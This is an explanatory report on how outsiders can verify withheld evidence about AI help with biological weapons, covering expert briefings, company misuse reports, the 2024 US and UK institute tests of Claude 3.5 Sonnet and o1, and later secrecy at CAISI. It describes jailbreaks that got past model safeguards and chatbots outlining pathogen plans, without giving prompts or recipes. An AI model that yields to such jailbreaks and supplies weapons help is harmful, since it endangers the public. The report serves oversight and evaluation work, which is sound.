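# Independent verification of undisclosed evidence on AI and biological weapons

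## What is withheld, and what an outside reviewer can confirm

Companies that build AI models test whether those models could help someone make a biological weapon, and some governments do too. They publish part of their findings and withhold the rest because they regard it as dangerous, commercially sensitive or a state secret. Independent verification here means that someone outside the company or agency examines the unpublished material and tells the public what conclusions it supports. There is little other evidence. According to Transformer's survey of the debate, *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, well-informed people still disagree about how worried to be because nobody has yet carried out an AI-enabled biological attack on the scale that some company leaders fear.

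In an early case, in the spring of 2023, Rocco Casagrande, a biochemist and former United Nations weapons inspector, took a black box of a dozen test tubes to a briefing for officials in the Eisenhower Executive Office Building, next to the White House. Bloomberg's podcast *The Threat of AI-Made Bioweapons* dates the briefing to April. The box was slightly bigger than a Rubik's Cube. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington’s Latest Security Obsession* (2024) reported that the tubes contained ingredients that could have started a pandemic if assembled correctly, and that a chatbot had supplied the recipe. A later commentary from RAND, the American research organisation, said the prop sent security officials a powerful message.

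The officials saw the tubes and heard the explanation. The public had to rely on press accounts published more than a year later, and those accounts conflict. *Biological weapons from AI?* (Chemjobber, 2024), a post on a chemist's blog, reproduces a long extract from Bloomberg's story. In that account, the pathogen was one that Claude, Anthropic's model, had suggested. Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, bought the synthetic DNA, and Casagrande put the box together. In The New York Times' *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026), Esvelt got the instructions from OpenAI's ChatGPT, then filled the tubes and packed the box himself for a colleague to carry in. Perhaps the two men used both chatbots at different stages. Newspaper readers cannot resolve the conflict, though anyone with the chat logs could do so in minutes.

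Buying synthetic DNA is a real step towards making a virus, so the blogger was too dismissive when he also objected that the DNA does nothing by itself and that a raw steak would have made about as good a prop. But the tubes did not show whether the chatbot had helped more than a library would have. That December, Casagrande (2023) publicly conceded much the same in *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande, PhD, Executive Chair of Gryphon Scientific*. He told Senator Chuck Schumer that his firm's tests could not by themselves determine whether the models' knowledge was enough to enable an attack, or whether a search engine would have served as well. He added that nobody had yet run a large enough experiment to find out.

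### The basic terms

The withheld quantity is uplift, meaning how much more able a person is to cause biological harm with an AI model than without it. A correct laboratory protocol from a model gives no uplift to a virologist who already knew it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on abuse of the company's models, uses the word slightly differently, for how much more harm an actor caused with AI than they would have without it, which an investigator can judge only after the event. Uplift evidence is anything that bears on how much uplift a model gives, such as test results, trials, transcripts and expert judgements.

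An information hazard is true information whose spread could enable harm. A working protocol for a pandemic virus is a clear example. A list of the steps that chatbots explain best might be another, since it would show an attacker which steps to use a chatbot for.

An outside evaluator runs its own tests on a model, as Casagrande's firm Gryphon Scientific did and as the nonprofit SecureBio does. An outside reviewer examines evidence that someone else produced. An attestation is a reviewer's public statement about evidence that the public cannot see.

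An AI company hired David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford University, as an evaluator to test a chatbot before its release. One night in the summer of 2025, the chatbot explained to him how to make a notorious pathogen resist treatment and outlined a plan for releasing it. Andrew Weber, a former assistant secretary of defense, and Susan Monarez, a former director of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, were reviewers who read Anthropic's misuse report before publication and spoke about it to the reporter Dustin Volz. Volz's article, *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, quotes Weber as calling the findings "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" at work. Anthropic's report is milder and does not assert that the scientists intended harm. Volz's account leaves open whether either reviewer saw the conversations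 the report was based on, so a reader cannot tell whether Weber knew more than Anthropic printed or took a darker view of the same pages.

### The withheld evidence and the reasons for withholding it

Test questions are the first material to be withheld. Gryphon wrote several dozen, covering the whole process from choosing a biological agent to releasing it, but Casagrande's statement lists only the topics. Transcripts are published only in part. Scientists gave the Times more than a dozen chatbot conversations, from which the newspaper quoted phrases, and Esvelt withheld other conversations as too dangerous to share. Reports of trials often omit the underlying data. Casagrande described the direction of one trial's results to Schumer but gave no scores.

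Companies also hold intelligence on threat actors, the people they catch misusing a model. Anthropic described five biological cases in September 2026. In one, someone sought help with a grant application for work on making the chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at escaping immunity. The request came through a platform that served virologists and evaded Anthropic's regional blocks. Anthropic said it was withholding the institutions, the countries and the specific agents or techniques, although it did name chikungunya.

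Holders of such evidence usually give one of four reasons for withholding it: hazard, commercial confidentiality, classification, and the need to keep test questions out of training data. Not all of these reasons protect the public. Relman asked the Times to leave out the name of the pathogen for fear of inspiring an attack, and he declined to name the chatbot, citing a confidentiality agreement with its maker. Withholding the pathogen's name protects everyone, but withholding the chatbot's name mainly protects the company, because customers and officials would have learned from it which product had produced the plan. Attackers could arguably have used the name too, but Relman did not give that reason, and the Times named ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude elsewhere in the same article. Confidentiality does have one public benefit, because companies may refuse to give outsiders access without it.

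Hazard is the strongest reason for withholding evidence and the hardest to check from outside, because readers can't see the text that would help them judge the danger. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all told the Times that the chats it had obtained lacked the detail someone would need to cause harm, and Google's biologists judged that the Gemini chats contained only publicly available information. If the companies are right, publishing those chats in full would do little harm, but it could be reckless if Esvelt and Relman are right about what chatbots can supply.

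Classification is a government's legal restriction on who may see information whose release it thinks would damage national security. It can protect the public, for instance by hiding weapons knowledge or an informant's identity, but it can also hide a weak analysis. It also reduces the number of people who can check the evidence, since reviewers need clearance, which is government authorisation to see classified material. Clearance and expertise do not always go together. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump aims to rebuild defenses against bioweapons as AI fears rise* (2026) reported, citing unnamed former officials, that the people covering biosecurity at the White House had included a junior fellow with no security clearance and two CIA staffers with little expertise in the field. Much of what governments learn about AI and biology may not be classified. The same article describes a series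 of private briefings that OpenAI held with the White House and half a dozen agencies.

One reason to withhold test questions is to keep them out of training data. Developers train models on text from the web, so if a test appears online, a later model may have memorised the answers and its score will overstate its ability. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* describes a set of virology questions that the writers intended to be impossible to find on the internet. Expert virologists with web access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own sub-areas. Keeping such questions secret helps keep the scores accurate, which helps protect the public. But a reviewer can read them in a closed room without putting them online, so this is not a reason to refuse a reviewer access.

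Anthropic added a reason outside these four. The people in its five cases are working scientists, and naming them or their laboratories could expose them to harm. This is a fair reason given how unsure the company was about their aims, but it also means that no outside biologist can look up the laboratories and form a view.

### Five claims a reviewer might confirm

The statement that an independent expert has reviewed the evidence may mean the expert confirmed that the evidence exists, that the public summary is fair, that the method was sound, that the conclusion follows from the evidence, or that the redactions (passages removed before publication) were justified. A reviewer who can confirm one of these may not be able to confirm another.

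Confirming that the evidence exists requires the least of a reviewer. The reviewer needs no knowledge of biology, but has to see the original records and have some way to tell that they are genuine, such as watching the company retrieve them from its own servers. This check would show which chatbot wrote the recipe in Casagrande's box.

To vouch for a summary, a reviewer needs to see all the evidence behind it. Chatbots can answer the same question differently each time, so Gryphon asked each of its questions at least ten times. The models got almost all of them right at least sometimes, and some critical ones right nearly always. A reviewer who saw only the best answers could not tell how reliable the models were, which matters a great deal to an attacker who cannot recognise a wrong answer. The same problem applies to Anthropic's five case studies, which the company presents as its most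 notable finds. It mentions separately that a sweep of 30 days of activity associated with adversarial state institutions found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. To confirm that the five cases give a fair picture, a reviewer would have to read the pool from which Anthropic drew them, and know enough biology to spot a worrying project under a dull title.

Judging whether a method is sound takes people who design experiments and test models, as well as biologists. In the trial that Casagrande described to Schumer, RAND and Gryphon had teams plan a biological attack on paper, some with a leading chatbot and some with only the internet. By his account, the chatbot teams did significantly better on the operational side of the plan and no differently on the science. He called this preliminary, because few teams took part, and offered two explanations for the lack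 of difference on the science. The models of 2023 may have made too many mistakes to be useful, or the participants may not have known how to use them, in which case the models could already help and the trial missed it. A reviewer would need the session records to choose between these explanations.

The second explanation is poor elicitation, meaning that testers did not draw out the model's full ability through prompting, tools or further training. The same concern arose in *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment of Anthropic's more recent finding that its model Mythos 5.1 could not replace the specialised expertise needed to design and deploy a novel chemical or biological weapon. The reviewers suspected poor elicitation in one automated test but could not be certain without more information.

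They still agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, based on the public evidence. But they could check only the inference, and had to take the reported results on trust. They found it highly concerning that no third party had been asked to make a preliminary assessment of the model or to verify the company's claims. Seeing more of the evidence does not always settle a dispute, either. Claude once gave Esvelt a recipe for a toxin that would sterilise rodents, and Esvelt thinks a biologist could adapt it to people fairly easily. Alexandra Sanderford, a safety leader at Anthropic, replied that plausible-sounding text is very far from what someone would need to act. A third expert could read the transcript and give an opinion, but that would not settle the disagreement, which is about what would happen in a laboratory.

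Judging redactions requires comparing the full and public versions. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, could do this for an Anthropic risk report about the automation of AI research rather than biology. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists among its evidence a version containing five passages that the public one lacks. In biology, a reviewer would also need to know the open literature well, since removing a fact that is already in print protects nobody, and to consider what a model could fill in. Gryphon gathered more than 20 biosecurity experts to map dangerous uses of chatbots, and one scenario they identified was a model reconstructing the redacted parts of sensitive scientific documents.

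### Questions to put to each case

The value of an attestation depends on facts about the arrangement behind it, such as who chose the reviewer and who paid, and a reader can usually find out some of them. Raj Panjabi, formerly the top biosecurity official at the White House, wants independent evaluators to test models before release and does not think voluntary company disclosures are enough (Panjabi (2026), in *I served as the White House’s top biosecurity official*). Yet Anthropic approached Gryphon, and the maker of the chatbot hired Relman. Payment by the company does not make a finding false. Relman has said publicly that the safeguards his client added after his tests (the training, filters and access rules meant to stop a model from giving harmful help) were insufficient, though he cannot name the client.

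It also matters whether the reviewer saw the raw records, a selection of them, or only a draft of the report, and who could block publication. According to the Bloomberg extract, Anthropic let Casagrande brief the government freely, which implies that the company could have refused. Casagrande described his public written statement to Schumer as a summary of "what can be shared publicly".

The public could check a little of the evidence about the test tubes for itself. Nearly three years after the briefing, reporters at the Times used a standard method of getting past ChatGPT's safeguards, and the chatbot discussed details of the virus at the centre of the demonstration. They could do this because ChatGPT is a public product and they knew which virus to ask about. Their readers do not know which virus it was, and companies keep changing the models. Google said its newest models would no longer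 respond to some of the prompts in the same article.

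## The joint American and British test reports of 2024

In late 2024 two government institutes tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before their release and then published reports. The institutes were the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and the UK AI Safety Institute (UK AISI), since renamed the AI Security Institute. Their report on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out on 19 November, the first time the two had published results of this kind, according to MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024). Their report on OpenAI's o1 followed on 18 December. Newer models overtook both long ago, so the scores are now only of historical interest, but the reports still show what the two governments were willing to tell the public about biology tests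 on unreleased models.

### The agreements behind the tests

Both companies took part voluntarily. On 29 August 2024, NIST announced in *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* that each had signed a memorandum of understanding with US AISI. The companies would give the institute their major new models before and after release, and the institute would suggest safety improvements, working closely with UK AISI. The memoranda were not legally binding, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024). A month earlier, *AI Safety Institute 'Cultivating Environment of Safety'* (Communications Daily, 2024) had reported that the institute could only encourage companies to share information, because it was not a regulator.

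The British arrangement was older. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* reports that Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic had promised UK AISI access to unreleased models before the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley in November 2023. That commitment was also voluntary, and access still depends on the companies' consent. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that the companies have since renegotiated the American agreements. Ticong's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from British testers before its release.

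It is not publicly known whether a company could delay, edit or block a report. The memoranda might answer this question for the American side, but NIST would not release them. A spokesperson cited "commercial sensitivities", according to Nextgov/FCW's *OpenAI, Anthropic to collab with NIST on AI safety testing* (2024). NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* both state that the institutes gave the company their findings before the model's release. Neither summary mentions whether the company could ask for changes.

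Telling the developer first is reasonable because it can then fix a problem before the public gets the model, but doing so also gave each company time with the findings before anyone else saw them. Anthropic released Sonnet four weeks before the report on it appeared, and OpenAI released o1 13 days before the report on that model. The published Sonnet report describes in some detail how testers got past the model's safeguards, so Anthropic evidently did not suppress everything unwelcome, but a reader cannot rule out that something worse was removed from the draft.

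### The test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet

US AISI and UK AISI wrote that they tested Sonnet during "a limited period of access" but gave no dates, so readers cannot tell whether they had days or weeks. Engineers, scientists and subject specialists on the institutes' staffs did the testing. They first tried their tests on a separate set of tasks, checked the results for faults that might have lowered the model's performance, and adjusted their prompts and software before running the full tests.

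The American and British testers tested a pre-deployment version of Anthropic's model and warned that an updated version might give different results. They identified the version they tested by the name of the public release, but gave two dates for that release, 22 October in the introduction and 10 October in the list of models. Anthropic's label for the model ends in 20241022, so 10 October is probably a mistake, but the discrepancy leaves some doubt about exactly which version it was.

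For biology, US AISI used LAB-Bench, a public set of 1,967 multiple-choice questions about practical research tasks. The institute chose it because models already scored at or near expert level on many tests of textbook knowledge, so further gains on those tests would reveal little. It used five of the eight categories, with 1,166 questions. SeqQA covers reading and manipulating DNA and protein sequences, CloningScenarios covers the multi-step work of joining pieces of DNA, and ProtocolQA covers finding faults in laboratory protocols. US AISI considered these three the most relevant to biological risk. FigQA and TableQA test whether a model can interpret the figures and tables in research papers.

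The human baseline came from LAB-Bench, which had tested experts with PhD-level training on the questions. The experts could use outside software on the sequence and cloning questions, so US AISI gave the models a programming tool with standard bioinformatics packages for those two categories. The experts could also skip questions, whereas the models had to choose an answer. To make the scores comparable, US AISI gave the experts the average credit they would have earned by guessing on each skipped question, so a skipped question with four options counted as a quarter of a correct answer.

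With the software, Sonnet did slightly better than the experts on SeqQA, the largest set of questions, about as well on TableQA, and significantly worse on the other three sets. Without it, Sonnet did significantly worse than the experts on every set except TableQA. A tester who had left out these few free packages would therefore have reported a weaker model. The software had no clear effect on the cloning questions.

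The institutes compared Sonnet with three models that were already public: the earlier Claude 3.5 Sonnet from June 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o from August and its o1-preview from September. NIST wrote in its summary that Sonnet performed comparably to these models in biology, and significantly worse than the experts in most instances.

US AISI reported the biology results in words and bar charts, with error bars of one standard error either side, but gave no percentages. For hacking, it reported that Sonnet had solved 32.5% of 40 public challenges, against 35% for the best comparison model. Leaving out the biology percentages looks like an unhelpful choice of format. Concern about releasing dangerous information does not explain it, because the questions were public and readers could estimate the scores from the charts.

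The institutes also tested Sonnet's safeguards, and these were the published tests most closely related to biological weapons. US AISI took requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful questions that has a category for chemical and biological weapons and drugs. It then tried jailbreaks, prompts meant to make a model answer a request it should refuse. A second language model graded the replies from 1 (no help) to 5 (exceptional). Without a jailbreak, 98% of the replies scored 1. With each of four jailbreaks, at least half scored 4 or 5. US AISI charted the results for chemical and biological requests separately and concluded that a jailbroken Sonnet could give helpful replies across several categories of harm.

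Using the same collection of requests, UK AISI got Sonnet to comply with 77.8% in a single attempt with one jailbreak, and with 97.8% in at least one of five attempts. But UK AISI counted a reply as compliant if it gave relevant information, and did not check on these requests whether the information was right. The American grader was supposed to consider accuracy, but it was a language model that US AISI had calibrated against 50 hand-graded replies. The results are therefore good evidence that the model's built-in safeguards were easy to get past, but weak evidence of what a would-be attacker would have gained by doing so.

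### The test of OpenAI's o1

A month later US AISI and UK AISI (2024) reported on o1, again after a limited period of access, without giving the dates. This time experts from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped US AISI with the biology. The institutes compared o1 with the same three models as before, plus the upgraded Sonnet.

The testers had an early version of o1 without all the safeguards that OpenAI planned for the public release. This may not have weakened the tests, since a model that refuses fewer questions shows more of its ability. A more serious problem was that this version often made mistakes when it called software tools or formatted its output. Staff wrote workarounds but cautioned that a version better at using tools might score higher, and NIST stated in its summary that the institutes made no claims about other versions. The institutes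 did not test o1's safeguards, so there are no jailbreak results to compare with Sonnet's.

US AISI used the same five question sets and again published no percentages for biology. The table gives its findings in words for both models. For SeqQA and CloningScenarios, the findings are for the models with software tools. The third column gives an upper limit on the uncertainty, calculated from the number of questions.

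| Question set | Questions | Largest standard error | Sonnet against experts | o1 against experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeqQA | 600 | 2 points | slightly better | weaker, but close |
| CloningScenarios | 33 | 9 points | significantly weaker | weaker; level by majority vote |
| ProtocolQA | 108 | 5 points | significantly weaker | weaker |
| FigQA | 181 | 4 points | significantly weaker | weaker |
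| TableQA | 244 | 3 points | similar | similar |

The standard error indicates how much a score might have changed if the testers had drawn other questions of the same kind. US AISI essentially calculated it by dividing the standard deviation of the scores on single questions by the square root of the number of questions. When each question is scored between 0 and 1, the standard deviation cannot be much more than 0.5. With 33 questions, a standard deviation of 0.5 gives a standard error of about 9 percentage points (0.5 divided by 5.7). A model that scored 50% on CloningScenarios could therefore easily have a true ability anywhere from about a third to two thirds. The error bars also don't cover how the score would change if the testers had set the model up differently, which may matter more.

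In the o1 test, when US AISI counted single answers to the cloning questions, o1 scored below the experts. When it asked each question 20 times and took the most common answer, o1 matched them. Only the elicitation had changed. US AISI did not try this method on SeqQA because running it on 600 questions would have cost too much, so outsiders don't know whether o1 would have caught up there too. The match on cloning is also tentative, because it rests on only 33 questions.

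US AISI also checked whether the multiple-choice format was inflating the models' scores, since models can sometimes reach the right option by eliminating the others. It rewrote 200 of the SeqQA questions so that the model had to produce the answer. On four of the five types of question, o1 and the other models generally did worse, so the multiple-choice scores probably overstate what o1 understood. But many of o1's wrong answers were off by one, such as a DNA fragment length of 380 where the answer key had 379, and received no credit. The scores on the rewritten questions therefore probably understate how useful o1 would be to someone working in a lab.

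### The missing British biology results

MLex correctly reported that only the American biology results appeared for Sonnet. The Sonnet report's only sentence about the British results is that UK AISI "is not publishing its findings in this domain at this time". The o1 report has the same sentence. Neither report gives a reason or describes the British biology tests.

The closest thing to a reason is in UK AISI's *The AI Safety Institute reflects on its first year*, published in the same month as the Sonnet report. It said the institute could not release all its results "since they often contain sensitive material", a general remark that did not mention Sonnet or biology. The post also described the kinds of test the institute ran: batches of automated questions, sessions in which experts on a threat probed a model, and trials in which novices attempted potentially harmful tasks with AI.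 Any of these could have been part of the Sonnet and o1 exercises.

UK AISI had published some biology findings earlier, in May 2024, when it released headline results from chemical, biological and other tests on models that were already public. Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch* reported that the institute would not name the models or their makers. The November and December reports named the models but left out the biology findings. As with the chatbot that Relman would not name, the reason for withholding information could have been hazard or the companies' interests, and the institute did not explain which.

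The sentence confirms only that British biology findings exist. The institute used identical words about two models from two companies, which looks more like a standing policy than a reaction to what it found. This somewhat weakens the argument that the findings must be bad because a reassuring result would have been safe to publish, though two cases are not many.

US AISI could publish more because it had asked safer questions. It acknowledged that its Sonnet tests covered only practical research tasks, not "unequivocally risky activities, such as biological weapons knowledge". If the British tests did cover such activities, the public got the half of the biology work less directly related to weapons. Anthropic and OpenAI may well have had both halves, since the institutes said they had shared their findings with the developers and mentioned no exception for biology.

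### Comparisons without a verdict

In both reports, the institutes warned readers not to treat the results as an indication of whether any system was "safe or appropriate for release". UK AISI wrote that its tests were not "government safety certificates" and that it never endorsed a model's safety. NIST called the findings preliminary because the testers had worked in "a limited time period with finite resources".

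The institutes compared new models with those already on the market. This can be useful to a government, because releasing a model that is no better than the ones people already have adds little to the danger. But the comparison is reassuring only to the extent that the older models are harmless, which the institutes did not assess. They also conceded that it "cannot provide a reliable comparison of capabilities". They had tuned their software for the two Sonnet models in the first test, which made them less likely to miss a real advance but may have made Sonnet look better relative to its rivals. They also gave every model the same number of attempts regardless of cost, although a user can often get a better result by paying for more.

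US AISI also did not measure uplift in either case. It compared the model with experts answering questions by themselves, which indicates whether the model can replace an expert on a test but not how much a novice would gain from using it. US AISI recommended laboratory studies to measure that gain. It wrote that without such studies and better tests, it remained "uncertain" how o1's abilities in biology would translate into real-world risk.

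The reports gave no verdict, so some readers reached their own. The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, wrote that the results on Sonnet's biology and safeguards raised "alarming questions", and noted that the model could match human experts when it used bioinformatics software. The jailbreak results give some cause for alarm, but the biology results give much less, because the model beat the experts on only one of five sets of questions, and only slightly.

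### What an outsider could reproduce

The American biology tests are the easiest part to repeat. The questions were public, and US AISI listed the categories, the software packages and the scoring rules. While Anthropic offered the released version of Sonnet, anyone willing to pay for the usage could put the same 1,166 questions to it. A similar score would be decent evidence that the institute had reported its result honestly, but a different score would be hard to interpret because the institute did not print its biology prompts, the version it tested may have differed from the released one, and outsiders could compare their score only with the height of a bar on a chart. The problem is worse for o1 because the testers had a faulty early version that OpenAI did not release in that form.

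Much of the rest is unavailable to outsiders. UK AISI wrote 32 of its 47 hacking tasks privately, partly to keep them out of training data. Both institutes disguised the jailbreaks they used, which is sensible when the attacks still work. NIST named the agencies whose experts had helped with the biology work on o1, but the institutes did not report what those experts did or thought. The reports give no result from the British biology tests that an outsider could try to repeat.

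Published numbers also let readers catch mistakes. The hacking chapter of the o1 report begins by giving o1 a success rate of 46% on UK AISI's apprentice-level tasks, the same as the best comparison model. A few pages later, and in NIST's summary, the figure for o1 is 36%. Readers can see that one of these figures is wrong, and that o1 either matched the comparison model or scored ten percentage points lower. The biology results contain no percentages, so a mistake of the same size there would be much harder to notice.

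## The American and British government institutes since 2025

In June 2025 the US Commerce Department renamed its AI testing unit, US AISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, Lutnick complained that censorship and regulation had long passed "under the guise of national security". But the department kept biology in the unit's remit, telling CAISI to lead unclassified evaluations of AI abilities that might threaten national security and to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It also told CAISI to guard American technology against burdensome foreign regulation, a task that fits awkwardly with looking for dangers in that technology.

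### Public reports on Chinese models

On 30 September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation comparing three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American models. It used 19 sets of tests, including private ones that CAISI had built with universities and other federal agencies. According to NIST's announcement, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every set. When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model responded to 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The announcement included no biology results.

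Lutnick said in the same announcement that "American AI dominates" and that the results showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The jailbreak figures support a warning about DeepSeek, but they are weak evidence about foreign AI in general, and a lower score in software engineering doesn't show that a model is dangerous. In their joint reports of 2024, the institutes had declined to draw any such conclusion from their tests.

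Later reports had similar subjects. In November 2025, CAISI evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on hacking, software engineering, scientific knowledge and mathematics. In May 2026, it published a report on another DeepSeek model. CAISI was not solely responsible for this focus, because President Trump's AI Action Plan had directed it to publish evaluations of Chinese models. But by that May, the Commerce Department counted more than 40 completed assessments, including some of unreleased models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. CAISI had therefore left most of its work unpublished even before it was told to stop publishing.

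The companies published some information about the institutes' work on American models. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes much deeper access than the institutes seem to have had in 2024. Anthropic gave both of them early versions of its jailbreak filters, copies of its models with and without safeguards, and internal documents on how the safeguards worked. The testers found a jailbreak so serious that the company redesigned the affected part of its defences. A company has little reason to invent a weakness in its own product, so what the account reports is believable. But Anthropic chose which findings to describe, credited most of them to the two institutes jointly, and did not mention biology.

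### The instruction to stop publishing

In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, four days after he started. Burns had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, and had given up Anthropic shares to take the post. Tom's Hardware cites a Washington Post report that White House officials were worried about his ties to Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration. Chris Fall replaced Burns as director.

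On 5 May the Commerce Department announced that Google, Microsoft and xAI would give CAISI their models before release. Within a week the announcement had disappeared from its website. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reported that neither the department nor the White House had immediately responded to a request for comment. In June a Wall Street Journal story, reprinted as Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, cited unnamed sources who said White House officials had told CAISI to take the announcement down while the administration finished an executive order on AI.

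The same story reported that officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, had given CAISI a broader instruction to stop publishing its model assessments while the government put the new order into effect. CAISI continued to test models and work with other agencies. The White House spokeswoman, Liz Huston, neither confirmed nor denied the instruction, saying that the entire administration was working closely together.

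CAISI did publish at least once more, releasing a joint assessment with UK AISI on 23 July (UK AISI and CAISI, 2026). It covered Kimi K3, Moonshot's newest model, and tested only hacking. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The publication fits the earlier pattern, since the model was Chinese and did worse than the American ones. Working with a British partner may also have made it easier to publish.

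Fall resigned in July, and the head of NIST, Arvind Raman, became acting director. In November, the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) reported that the unit still had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Three months earlier, the administration had finished the framework that the order called for, so the original reason for the pause seems weak, unless officials count later work as part of carrying out the order.

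### The June order and the unpublished framework

Trump signed the order, number 14409, on 2 June 2026 (White House, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. They also had to choose a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models cross it, after consulting other officials.

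The three agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with the developers. A company can use it to ask whether a model in development counts as covered. It can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and help choose those partners. The order expressly does not authorise a compulsory licence. It provides for consultation with the Commerce Department through the director of NIST, but does not name CAISI. The agencies may share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but the order does not provide for telling the public.

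A White House official confirmed on 3 August that the framework was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The framework was still unpublished in September. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that neither the government nor the companies had to release the results of a review, or even disclose that one had taken place. The public learned that OpenAI had submitted its Astra model from Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, who called the process "productive".

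The government has published nothing showing that the framework covers biology. The order does not mention biology or chemistry, and *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the finished framework's tests as cybersecurity assessments. The unpublished text may cover more. CAISI may also be testing for biological risks under its own agreements with the companies, since its 2025 remit includes them. But if the framework follows the order, a model that was excellent at designing pathogens but poor at hacking would fall below the threshold, and the government would have no reason under the order to request early access to it.

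The government soon acted on evidence that outsiders could not examine. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. According to a letter from five U.S. senators (2026), the department cited an undisclosed national security concern, and Anthropic had to switch both models off worldwide because it could not check users' nationality in real time. The department lifted the last restrictions on 30 June. The senators wrote that officials or others had later described the concern as a narrow jailbreak finding. That description leaves unclear whether the jailbreak exposed help with hacking, biology or something else, and whether it justified the shutdown. CAISI seems to have tested Mythos days before the order, but according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, its results apparently had little influence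 on the decision.

### The questions from Congress

Ted Budd (2026), a Republican senator, wrote to the White House on 26 June, less than three weeks after the Journal's story. He asked it to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that published findings help other researchers, and that CAISI had used its reports on DeepSeek to warn businesses about security flaws.

The five senators wrote on 3 August to ask what public standards the administration uses to decide that a model is a security risk, what role CAISI has in such decisions, and whether independent experts could take part in the benchmarking. They asked for an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary.

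Ro Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, asked the most direct questions. In a letter dated 13 August, he asked Lutnick to justify the removal of the directors, the deletion of the page on testing agreements and the block on assessment reports, and to reply by 1 September. Khanna describes Fall's departure inconsistently, as a resignation on the letter's first page and as a removal by the White House on its second. His main worry was that CAISI had reportedly stopped publishing findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models.

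None of the three letters mentions biology, though the senators' request for public standards would cover it. No member of Congress asked in these letters what CAISI had found about biological weapons or whether anyone outside the government could check its findings.

### The arguments over secrecy

By autumn the unit had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report in The Information that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology director. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked CAISSI officials to report informally to a White House office.

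One argument for closer control is expertise, though it is weaker for biology than for cybersecurity. Budd, while asking for publication, called the NSA's knowledge of cybersecurity "world-class", and an agency that knows how foreign hackers work can probably design better hacking tests than a small civilian office. But the NSA specialises in codes and computer networks, and the order does not give a deciding role to any agency that specialises in disease.

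The danger of disclosure is a better argument for secrecy in biology, where keeping reports secret is the safest way to let government experts write freely about dangerous details.

Testers who work near the president's advisers and never publish might also have more influence with them. A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring CAISSI's leaders closer to where decisions on AI were made. Some people told the Associated Press that proximity to Trump could bring the unit more prominence and perhaps more money. The Mythos episode partly supports this, since CAISI had the technical staff but little influence.

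The main objection is that outsiders could not tell if the White House toned down a finding. Critics told the Associated Press that officials might alter or mute results in deference to the technology industry. There is no public evidence that anyone has done so, but so little is published that such evidence would be unlikely to appear. The administration has a motive, because it wants American companies to lead the world in AI. Lutnick's remarks on DeepSeek also suggest that politicians will readily use test reports as advertising. Readers could check those remarks against figures CAISI had published, which they could not do if the report were classified.

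The Journal reported that analysts thought CAISI could share its findings with the public and other researchers because it was a civilian agency, and that this would probably end if the security agencies took more control. Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, told the Associated Press that the government should publicly explain such important decisions.

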